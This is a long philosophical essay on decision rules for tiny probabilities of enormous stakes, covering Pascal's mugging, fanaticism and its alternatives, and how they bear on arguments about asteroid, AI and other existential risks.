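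Pascal can test whether the probability is what bothers him by imagining a gamble with known odds. Suppose he is certain that an honest machine will toss a fair coin 53 times and give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days if every toss lands heads. The chance is about 1 in 9 quadrillion, and the expected gain is about 111 days. There is no liar, no guesswork about the odds, and no prize for refusing to play. If he still wouldn't give up one happy day to play, he disagrees with maximising expected value, and changing how likely he thinks the mugger is to deliver won't settle that.

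## Decision rules for tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

If Pascal turns down even the honest machine, he needs a rule other than maximising expected value for choosing between gambles. Philosophers have proposed several, but following any of them leads to strange choices in some cases.

### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a smaller good for certain, however tiny the chance. More exactly:

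For any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite good y such that getting y with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting x for certain.

*Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online guide to utilitarianism, describes a choice between a guaranteed good, Utopia, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a larger one, Mega Utopia. However good Utopia is, a fanatic would give it up for that chance, provided Mega Utopia is good enough. In the negative version of fanaticism, a tiny chance of a large enough loss is worse than a smaller loss for certain. Arguments for making great sacrifices to avoid a minute risk of extinction rely on something like the negative version.

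Fanatics don't have to accept every long shot. Fanaticism says that for any fixed probability, however small, some prize is large enough to justify the gamble. A fanatic can therefore refuse the mugger if their credence in his promises falls faster than the promises grow. In a forum discussion, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, one defender of fanaticism accepts the wager in moral cases but thinks the mugging is avoidable, because the mugger is acting strategically and a better decision rule might account for that. The defender admits to having no such rule yet, and it wouldn't help with the machine, which doesn't act strategically.

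Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because a probability p of an outcome worth more than x/p has a higher expected value than a certain outcome worth x, however small p is. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into running happy minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future. Even if the donation has only a 1 in 10^100 chance of making the research succeed, funding the research has the higher expected value if enough happy lives depend on its success.

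A traditional defence of maximising expected value is that the average result of many gambles is very likely to be close to their expected value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, uses a story to show that this defence fails when the chance of winning is tiny. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a biased coin. Heads would create an enormous number of happy planets, while tails would mean fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. The chance of getting at least one head in 20 million tosses, which would take a billion years, is one in a googolplex. The prize is so large that people who maximise expected value accept every time. They are almost certain to suffer for the whole billion years, so they can't justify their choice by what happens in the long run.

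Wilkinson admits that his own intuition rejects fanaticism, but he thinks intuitions about probability are too poor to settle the matter. He cites a finding that jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. This is a fair reason to look for arguments instead of relying on intuition, though it doesn't support fanaticism by itself. People's intuitions about enormous prizes may be just as poor, and some arguments for fanaticism rely on them.

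### Fifty thousand trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the prize by ten and the probability of getting it by 0.999.

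| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 1/2 |
| 13,808 | 10^13,808 | about 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^−22 |

Every trade looks excellent, since it makes the prize ten times larger and costs a thousandth of the chance of winning it. But after 50,000 trades she has swapped a certain year for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features:

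- Recklessness, their name for what is nearly the same view as fanaticism. The last ticket, or one like it with a larger prize, is better than the first.
- Timidity. Sometimes no finite increase in the prize can make up for a drop in its probability, however strict the standard for calling the drop slight.
- Non-transitivity. One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

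To see why, suppose a theory is not timid. Then, on some standard of a slight drop in probability, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for such a drop. Starting with any prize for certain, we can lower its probability in slight steps, raising the prize enough each time to make each ticket better than the one before. A finite number of steps reaches any probability above zero. If betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. This holds however large the starting prize and however small the final probability, so the theory is reckless.

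A timid person might say that even a slight drop in the chance of an enormous prize is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose it is changed to have a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. The new plan might save one life fewer, but it is 99 times as likely to save 9,000 more, so it seems clearly better. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves no one. If a timid theory implies that this final plan is no better than the original, it also implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement, which is harder to accept than refusing one of the devil's trades.

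Someone who gives up transitivity can lose money repeatedly. If the woman prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, the devil can charge her a small fee for every trade, sell her back the first ticket and begin again.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would rather give up the search for a general theory. His blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and may set it aside when it leads to paradox. The woman could stop after a few trades without consulting a theory, but wherever she stops, she refuses a trade very like the one she has just accepted. His advice also doesn't help people who disagree about whether a real danger is improbable enough to ignore.

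### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson has other arguments for fanaticism that don't assume people should maximise expected value. The best known uses the Egyptology objection, which philosophers first raised against judging a population by its average welfare. Judging by the average can make the choice between two policies today depend on how many people thrived in ancient Egypt, even though neither policy affects them. Wilkinson argues that people who deny fanaticism face the same problem.

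If the value of a world has an upper limit, a historian's estimate of past populations can change someone's decision, even though nothing they do can affect the past. Suppose they value a world with N happy lives at N / (N + 10 billion), which never reaches 1. They can create one billion happy lives for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 50 billion. If there are no other lives, the certain option is worth 0.091 and the gamble 0.083, so they should choose the certain option. If 100 billion happy people lived in the past, the certain option adds 0.0008 to the world's value and the gamble adds 0.0028, so they should gamble.

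In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes a rule that avoids this and still rejects fanaticism about goods. It gives n happy lives a utility of −2^−n, which rises towards zero as n grows but never reaches it. Adding a fixed number of lives elsewhere multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. But if each miserable life subtracts one from n, one such life for certain is better than a one-in-a-million chance of twenty, so the rule leads to extreme fanaticism about harms. Russell proves more generally that any theory that ignores unaffected lives and satisfies several other plausible conditions must be fanatical about goods, harms or both.

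Wilkinson's second historical argument relies on stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Almost all decision theorists agree that the dominant gamble is better. An opponent of fanaticism would refuse some long shots in favour of a safe option. But suppose the value of each option also includes the unknown amount of good in the ancient Indus Valley. With the right kind of uncertainty about that amount, the long shot dominates the safe option, so the opponent must prefer it. Yet if ancient history shouldn't affect the choice, the opponent already knows that they would refuse the long shot once archaeologists settled the amount, whatever it turned out to be.

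### St Petersburg games

Russell argues that the general principles behind these arguments also count against fanaticism. His proofs use the St Petersburg game, which pays 2^n if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite. A player who maximises expected value would therefore give up any prize they won to play again.

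Fanaticism implies that some games are better than any prize they could pay, even if we don't assume that options should be ranked by expected value. Beckstead and Thomas start with some prize and pick a second so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain. They then pick a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A single game that offers all these chances is better than any of its prizes. A fanatic can avoid this conclusion only by denying that if one option always turns out at least as well as another, it is at least as good, which Beckstead and Thomas find even harder to accept.

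The argument about the Indus Valley relies on a principle Russell calls Negative Reflection. Under this principle, one option isn't better than another if, for every possible answer to some question, it wouldn't be better given that answer. Fanaticism allows games that are better than any single finite prize, even though every prize they pay is finite. If two such games are independent and every prize in the second is slightly larger, the second stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. But once the second game has paid its prize, the unplayed first game is better than that prize, whatever it is. By Negative Reflection, the second game therefore isn't better. Given stochastic dominance, then, fanaticism contradicts Negative Reflection, and the premises of Wilkinson's argument can't all be true.

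Russell also tests separability, the principle that what happens in a distant galaxy, beyond anyone's influence, shouldn't affect which local option is better. Suppose a St Petersburg game creates w happy lives, where w may be 2, 4, 8 and so on. Two other lotteries use the same coin tosses and one extra toss:

| Extra toss | Lottery X | Lottery Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 life | 2w − 1 lives | 2w lives |
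| Tails | 2w − 1 lives | 1 life | 2w lives |

Taken alone, X has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of creating three and a 1/8 chance of creating seven. At each probability, this is one life fewer than the St Petersburg game creates, so the game dominates X. It dominates Y for the same reason. By separability, two copies of the game, one here and one in the distant galaxy, should be better than X here and Y there. But both options create exactly 2w lives every time. Separability therefore implies that a result is better than itself, at least if only the number of happy lives matters.

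A fanatic can restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, where it causes no contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell replies that the reason for believing the restricted principle, that distant events are irrelevant, supports the unrestricted one equally well. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) maintains that the premises of the Egyptology argument can be defended against such objections. Even so, Russell's results remove much of the appeal of accepting fanaticism for the sake of an otherwise tidy theory, since opponents of fanaticism can keep some of these principles in full while fanatics have to restrict them.

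### The Pasadena game and the value of the future

A fanatic might dismiss games with infinitely many outcomes because nobody will ever play one. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that real choices may have the same problem. His main example is the Pasadena game, which also depends on the toss n that first lands heads. The player wins 2^n/n if n is odd and loses 2^n/n if n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

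1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms approaches about 0.69 in that order, but it can approach any total in other orders. No order is the right one, so the game has no expected value, and maximising expected value doesn't determine whether someone should play.

The problem also affects any option with some chance of leading to a Pasadena game, since that option has no expected value either. Somebody could conceivably play such a game for moral stakes one day. If the probability of that is above zero, and lives count equally whenever they occur, the total value of the future has no expected value whatever anyone does, so saving a life is no better than not saving it. Wilkinson doubts this argument, since people may know that nobody will ever play the game, but he thinks he has a more convincing one for the same conclusion.

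De Blanc's theorem shows that expected utility is undefined when utilities are unbounded, but only for agents who consider every computable environment. Wilkinson argues that ordinary evidence about the future may be enough to cause a similar problem. He finds that several published extensions of expected value theory fail to solve it, and describes a stronger one that may succeed. If he is right, people who say that reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value need that extension, or some other addition to the theory, before they can compare their options.

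### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest way to avoid fanaticism is small-probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714, the naturalist Buffon took it up later in the century, and the philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived it. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal can ignore a mugger whose chance of being honest is 1 in 10 quadrillion, whatever the mugger promises. But according to Wilkinson (2020), Smith prefers to set the threshold below the least probable outcome of any gamble with finitely many outcomes. That version deals with the St Petersburg and Pasadena games but doesn't let Pascal ignore the mugger, because the mugging has only a few outcomes.

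With a threshold of one in a million, the dying woman accepts 13,808 of the devil's trades. By that point she has given up a guaranteed year of life for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormously long one, which is hardly less reckless than making all 50,000 trades. She then refuses the next trade, though it would make the prize ten times larger and its probability only 0.1% lower. A different threshold would change where she stops, but she would still treat two nearly equal probabilities completely differently.

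Discounting can also depend on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose an asteroid has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying humanity this century. That is above the threshold, but if we split the event up by the day of impact, each possibility has a probability of about 1 in 3.7 billion. A rule that ignores each of these would ignore the whole danger. If an outcome can take any value in a continuous range, every exact value has probability zero, and the rule would ignore everything.

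Beckstead and Thomas fix this with tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. The asteroid risk now counts however we divide it, because the total probability of the worst outcome is above the threshold. But a chance of creating 10^80 good lives is still no better than a chance of creating one, if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it.

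A different problem arises when many people can each reduce a risk slightly. If a million people can each lower the probability of a catastrophe by one in a billion, together they can lower it by one in a thousand. But if each person ignores such a small chance of making a difference, nobody acts. Kosonen examines whether they should judge their efforts collectively, and finds problems with that too.

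People who discount small probabilities may also pay for trades that leave them worse off whatever happens. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million. It prefers a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a million lives, which saves 100 lives in expectation, to saving one life for certain. Now suppose it has that gamble, but only if a gate opens, and the gate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening. The chance of saving a million lives is then 1 in 10 million, so the agent ignores it and pays a small fee to swap the gamble for saving one life if the gate opens. If the gate stays shut, the agent has lost the fee. If the gate opens, the agent prefers the gamble again and pays a second fee to swap back, so it has paid two fees for the gamble it already had.

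An agent that looks ahead can refuse the first trade because it knows it would later reverse the trade. But it would then be willing to pay someone to take away its later choice. It could instead resolve to keep the single life, but if the gate opened, it would have to turn down an option it then considered a hundred times better. Kosonen concludes that such sequences are a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities.

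### Bounded utility

A utility function is bounded if there is a limit that the utility of a finite outcome cannot exceed. If the woman gives x years of happy life a utility of x / (x + 100), the limit is 1. She accepts five of the devil's trades, which gives her a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. She refuses the sixth because 100,000 years already has a utility of 0.999, and a million years would add less than 0.001. On the same scale, one happy day is worth about 1/36,500 of the limit, so she would not give up a day for a smaller chance than that, whatever she was promised.

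However, the limit has to be low enough to rule out such offers. If her formula used 10^20 days instead of 100 years, Bostrom's mugger could still persuade her with 1,000 quadrillion days at odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, because she would value his offer at about 99 times the day she gave up.

Bounded utility keeps more of the attractive principles than discounting small probabilities does. Someone with a bounded utility function can maximise expected utility, never values a gamble more than every prize it could yield, and satisfies the principle about learning, which fanaticism violates. Kosonen points out that the standard axioms for maximising expected utility require the utility function to be bounded.

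The cost shows up in choices where no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin:

- The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails.
- The second gives 10^80 years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails.

If 10^10 years is close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery makes the first bet better. The limit also causes trouble when utility depends on the whole world's population, as in the earlier example where the historian influenced the choice. Russell avoids that influence by giving each galaxy its own limit, but then no number of extra happy lives in one galaxy can make up for a large enough loss in another.

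A lower limit on utility is even harder to defend. Beckstead and Thomas point out that further years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of suffering. Yet a planner whose utility was near the lower limit would see little reason to prevent more. Kosonen adds that if the value of a world is the sum of everyone's welfare, a rule that bounds utility sometimes recommends gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some people.

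### Risk-weighted rules

People may also dislike risk. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a function r changes the weight given to probabilities. A chance p of a prize with utility u, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) × u instead of p × u. If r(p) is p², a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%, so someone who uses that function would rather save one life for certain than take a 50% chance of saving three.

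This doesn't prevent fanaticism, as Beckstead and Thomas explain. The mugger's chance of 1 in 10^16 now gets a weight of 1 in 10^32, so he has to promise more than 10^32 happy days instead of 10^16, which he can do because he can name any number. The devil's trades also remain attractive, because each multiplies the prize by ten and the weight by about 0.998. Only a limit on utility, or a function that gives small probabilities no real weight, would change the result, and both bring back the problems already described.

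Risk aversion makes the problem worse for threats. The same function gives more weight to the worst outcomes, so a one-in-a-million chance of disaster counts as about two in a million. A risk-averse person who resists Bostrom's promise may therefore give in more readily to Yudkowsky's threat.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that rationality may require only that we reject stochastically dominated options. This rule is so weak that it seems to permit almost anything. For example, if a donor can either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200, neither option dominates, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one life and the gamble is more likely to save at least two.

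Tarsney shows that the rule demands much more of people who care about the total value in the world and are uncertain what that total is. Suppose the donor cares about how many lives everyone saves, and that the probability she gives to each number of lives others might save becomes 2.7 times smaller for every thousand lives it lies above or below her best guess. The gamble then gives her a better chance of reaching any given total than the certain option does. The rule therefore requires her to take the gamble, even though she doesn't maximise expected value.

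But if the chance of success is one in a million, no prize is large enough to require her to gamble. Saving one life for certain lowers the chance of falling short of any low total by about 0.1%. A gamble can't lower that chance by more than its own probability of success. So in this example, long shots with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 are always optional. Tarsney thinks this matches the common view that chasing them is neither irrational nor required.

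Which long shots the donor must take depends on the scale of her uncertainty. If the scale were 10 million lives, she would have to take a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million people. Someone who cares equally about all happy days, and whose uncertainty about the rest of the universe has a scale of 10^20 of them, would even have to accept the offer of 1,000 quadrillion days from Bostrom's mugger. That much uncertainty isn't absurd for someone who counts distant galaxies and the far future. The rule therefore lets people decline the most extreme long shots, but perhaps not all the ones they would like to.

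The rule also makes a person's obligations depend on how unsure they are about distant events. Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley was meant to discredit this dependence, but Tarsney accepts and defends it. Without such uncertainty, the rule permits a donor to save one life for certain when she could have had a 99% chance of saving a million. Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism half-hearted because, on his view, a long shot is neither better nor worse than the safe option.

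Russell thinks it would be premature to be confident in any of the consistent positions. For someone who grants the mugger a tiny but fixed probability, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Verdict on the mugging | What must be given up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value, with no limit on value | Pay, if the promise is large enough | The certainty of any finite good, for a small enough chance of a larger one; Negative Reflection; any verdict where expected values are undefined |
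| Ignore small probabilities | Refuse, if the chance of honesty is below the threshold | Similar treatment of nearly equal probabilities; protection against some losing sequences of trades |
| Maximise a bounded utility | Refuse, if the limit is low enough | The idea that more lives always matter about as much; either indifference to unaffected lives or the ability to offset losses in one place with gains in another |
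| Risk-weighted utility, with no limit | Pay, but only for a larger promise | Ordinary bets with good odds, and fanaticism still follows |
| Reject only stochastically dominated options | Optional, unless uncertainty about the rest of the world is vast | A verdict in many ordinary choices; separability |
| Abandon transitivity | Refusal is possible | A consistent ranking from best to worst; protection against trading in circles |
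| Set formal theory aside | Refuse | Any general account of when to stop |

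## Which catastrophic risks are Pascalian

People often dismiss warnings of catastrophe as Pascal's muggings. If the probability of the catastrophe really is tiny, the choice of decision rule matters a great deal, because the rules disagree most about tiny probabilities. Otherwise, ordinary reasoning about risk may be enough. Yudkowsky, who invented the term, has complained that people now use it for any appeal to high stakes, whether or not the probability is low.

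Someone who calls an argument Pascalian may mean any of these things:

- The probability is tiny.
- The probability has almost no evidence behind it.
- The conclusion survives however small anyone makes the probability.

All three are true of Bostrom's mugging, where Pascal has almost nothing to base his tiny probability on and the mugger can always raise his offer. With real dangers, some of the three can be true without the others.

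### Precautions against one-in-a-million risks

An argument can rest on a tiny probability without being Pascalian, as a lot of ordinary safety work does. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight. Airliners can reach a nearby airport on their other engine, so engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for it in simulators and discuss it in a briefing before every take-off. Skipping one briefing would raise the chance of a crash by far less than one in a million, but hardly anyone thinks the briefings are a mistake.

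Voting is similar. In a fairly close election with n voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly between 1/n and 10/n. With 50 million voters, that is at most 1 in 5 million. But if the better party's victory is worth $100 to each of those voters, a single vote has an expected value of $100 to $1,000, which seems worth an hour's effort.

The chance that an asteroid impact would end humanity is perhaps between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per century. It is lower still now that astronomers have looked for the largest asteroids and found none on course to hit the Earth. Most people are glad that astronomers looked, even though the chance was so small.

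These examples suggest that a one-in-a-million risk can deserve attention, though they don't show the same for a risk of 1 in 10^60. Any cut-off also depends on what we count as a single risk. Suppose crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who does it once a day for 70 years has about an 18% chance of serious injury over that time.

The evidence behind the probabilities better explains why these precautions seem sensible. Airlines have records of millions of flights, political scientists have the results of past elections, and astronomers can calculate orbits. If we calculated from a well-tested model that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving all eight billion people, it would save 0.008 lives in expectation, and we could compare that with its price in the ordinary way.

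But good evidence doesn't remove everything people dislike about the mugging. We know the exact odds of the honest machine that pays out after 53 heads in a row, and many people would still refuse to play. Poor evidence also doesn't always make a precaution foolish. A hiker who meets an unfamiliar snake has little idea whether it is venomous, but has good reason to step back.

We can test an argument by dividing the probability by a thousand, then by a million, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The result depends on the argument as well as the danger. If a vote were a million times less likely to decide the election, for example, it would be worth less than a cent. When the stake is finite, a large enough cut in the probability must change the recommendation, so it matters how large that cut has to be. This seems the most useful of the three tests, because it identifies arguments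 that hardly any evidence could overturn.

| | Is the probability tiny? | Is there little evidence behind it? | Does the conclusion survive almost any cut in the probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | Yes, for one flight | No | No |
| Voting | Yes, in a large election | No | No |
| Asteroid defence | Yes | No | Only if an enormous future is at stake |
| Collider risk | Yes | Not about the known physics, but yes about what happens if the physics is wrong | Only if an enormous future is at stake |
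| AI catastrophe | Many experts think the danger isn't, but one person's effect on it may be | Yes, mostly judgement | Only if an enormous future is at stake |

### Baseline risk and risk reduction

The usual defense of people who worry about AI is that the probabilities they assign aren't small. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a minute probability and then appealed to the vast number of future people. Brennan argues that 10% is an ordinary probability. If a library gave away free ice cream one day a week and you had forgotten which day, nobody would call you Pascalian for going to look on a one-in-seven chance.

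Brennan doesn't accept the 10%, because people who find the evidence for extinction convincing tend to take jobs trying to prevent it and spend their time with others who agree, so their estimates are not a fair sample. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, which is still not tiny, since roughly that share of people have red hair. People who make malaria vaccines or new batteries would laugh if asked whether their technology could cause human extinction, and Brennan thinks a technology needs strict regulation if its makers take that question seriously.

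Brennan's reply answers anyone who says the danger is too improbable to think about. But some sceptics who call AI risk Pascalian are objecting to the evidence, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and the reply doesn't address their objection. They would object to a 10% estimate as much as to a one-in-a-billion estimate.

Another objection accepts the 10% figure. Someone who works in AI safety commented on Brennan's post that even if the risk is substantial, a typical person's influence on it may be vanishingly small. The philosopher Elliott Thornley developed this into a full argument in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026). He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in return for your wallet. The stranger points out that the probability of hell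 is 50%, but that is no reason to pay him, because the chance that your wallet makes any difference is still tiny.

Thornley is right that we have to separate the baseline risk, which is the probability that a catastrophe happens, from the risk reduction, which is how much a given action lowers that probability. In his example, the baseline risk is 50% and the action barely reduces it. The baseline risk from asteroids is tiny, but searching for them might remove much of it.

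Commenters on Thornley's post replied that the argument is usually about what governments or societies should do. Thornley accepted that it is uncontroversial to assume a government can probably do something about a high risk, so the argument need not state it. He had been thinking of individuals deciding whether to work on AI safety. Another commenter pointed out that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one, which is also a problem for rules that ignore small probabilities.

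The probability of a catastrophe can be large even when one person can barely change it. Suppose, as a rough example, that AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that 10,000 people working together can lower this to 9%. They would save 80 million lives in expectation. Each person's equal share is a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk, or 8,000 expected lives. If the risk starts at only 1% and they again remove a tenth of it, each person's share is one in 10 million, or 800 expected lives.

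An equal share may greatly overstate what one more person adds. Others might have done the same work, and the most useful projects probably already have staff. If the next person adds a hundredth of an equal share, they save 80 lives in expectation with the 10% baseline and eight with the 1% baseline. Someone who could save 100 lives by donating to a reliable charity should donate instead. Their work on AI safety would have to lower the risk by at least 1 in 80 million to do as much good.

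So one person's work on AI safety can be a long shot without being a mugging. Its value depends on debatable quantities, such as how much the whole effort achieves and how much one more worker adds. The calculation also assumes that the work helps. People in the field think some of their colleagues' projects make a catastrophe more likely, so each of them should subtract the chance of doing harm. Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough that the work isn't a mugging, because anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That is weak evidence, because having a distant connection to a president doesn't mean being able to change the president's mind.

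The size of the sacrifice matters too. Voting takes an hour, while a career takes forty years, and some people who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference for an hour's work would not spend a career on the same chance. Someone who dislikes risk can treat this as a separate objection, but someone who maximises expected value can't, because their calculation already includes the sacrifice.

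### Bostrom's 10^52 lives

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that a technologically mature civilisation could support at least 10^52 future lives, including minds running on computers. He supposed that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. He then valued lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10^−20) at a hundred billion times a billion lives (10^20).

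*Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a forum discussion, points out that Bostrom's own inputs give a larger answer:

10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30

He had understated the result by a factor of ten billion, but the error makes no difference to his conclusion. With 10^50 expected lives at stake, lowering the risk by 10^−50 is worth as much as saving one person for certain. A donor could divide a project's estimated benefit by a trillion trillion, and it would still outweigh almost everything else.

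Nobody can estimate an effect of 10^−50, or even say whether it is positive. Brennan, who rejects arguments of this kind, asks how we could rule out that extinction would be good because it would allow a species of wise and blissful crabs to evolve. That is unlikely, but we can't show that its probability is small enough to ignore when a difference of 10^−50 matters. These rival possibilities resemble the rival gods in Pascal's wager. They are a much smaller problem for a project that lowers the risk by one in a thousand through a mechanism we understand.

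Bostrom's own estimates are not Pascalian. His defenders can fairly say that he was illustrating how much is at stake, and that he thinks the real risk is far higher than 1% and that people can do far more about it. But anyone who uses the calculation to argue that a particular project is worth funding, without good evidence that the project works, is making a Pascalian argument by all three tests.

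Bostrom also proposed that people who care equally about all generations should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects that many actions could improve the long-term future in other ways. Focusing only on existential risk would make sense if every likely future were either extremely good or nearly worthless, but a future in between is also possible. So even someone who accepts the 10^52 lives needn't conclude that preventing extinction is all that matters.

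### High risk and a short future

Thorstad doubts that the future is worth so much to people who think that extinction is likely. In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he begins with a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of humanity's future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) / r

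With a 20% risk, the future is worth four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone lowers the risk in this century by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v × (1 − r) / r for the later ones, which comes to v / r. Multiplying the rise by this value gives

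f × r × (v / r) = f × v

In this model, the value of cutting the risk by a given fraction for one century doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20% or at 2%, and removing it entirely is worth exactly one century. A higher risk leaves less future to save, which pessimists often overlook when they assume that it makes prevention more valuable. Lowering the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is therefore worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk starts at 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it starts at 20%.

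Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are better than this one, but not much more if the risk is high. Suppose value grows with the square of time, so that the hundredth century from now is 10,000 times as valuable as this one. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and five million times if it is 0.02%. At a constant 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting a million years is about 10^−969, so even 10^52 lives at the end of that time would have almost no expected value.

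The pessimist can avoid this conclusion by accepting the time of perils hypothesis, which says that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level. Thorstad finds that if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 1 in 10,000 per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. The same cut is worth three centuries if the danger lasts 20 centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts 50. He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The person facing the dangerous weekend should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday, while the other will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

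Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. Some people expect humanity to become wiser and more united. But a few countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so if one of them began to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, and the pessimist needs a much larger change than that. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids could also send one towards the Earth. Others hope that humanity will spread to other planets. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism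 and the time of perils* that this would mostly help against natural hazards, which Ord puts at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, replies that a constant risk is the wrong model. Nuclear war can happen in any year, so the danger accumulates. But the danger from machines more intelligent than people could largely pass if humanity survives their arrival. Such machines might even protect humanity from all other risks, a possibility that Thorstad deliberately leaves aside. The post suggests a 5 or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgement.

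Someone who puts this probability at 5% isn't relying on a tiny probability, but still has little evidence for that figure. In a discussion of his work, Thorstad grants that on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis would restore the enormous value of reducing existential risk. This supports his opponents' arithmetic but makes their argument more Pascalian, because if one in a million is enough, hardly any evidence against the hypothesis could change the conclusion. A high risk of extinction makes the problem worse, because it makes the enormous future less likely.

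### A case based on people now alive

Preventing the deaths of billions of people can be justified without appealing to an enormous future population. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war over the next century, they put the combined risk at about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. An American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

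Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose precautions that include better protective equipment, systems that detect new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They discount this at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. Americans alive today would receive about $517 billion of it, so the precautions are worth their cost even if the benefits to future generations are ignored.

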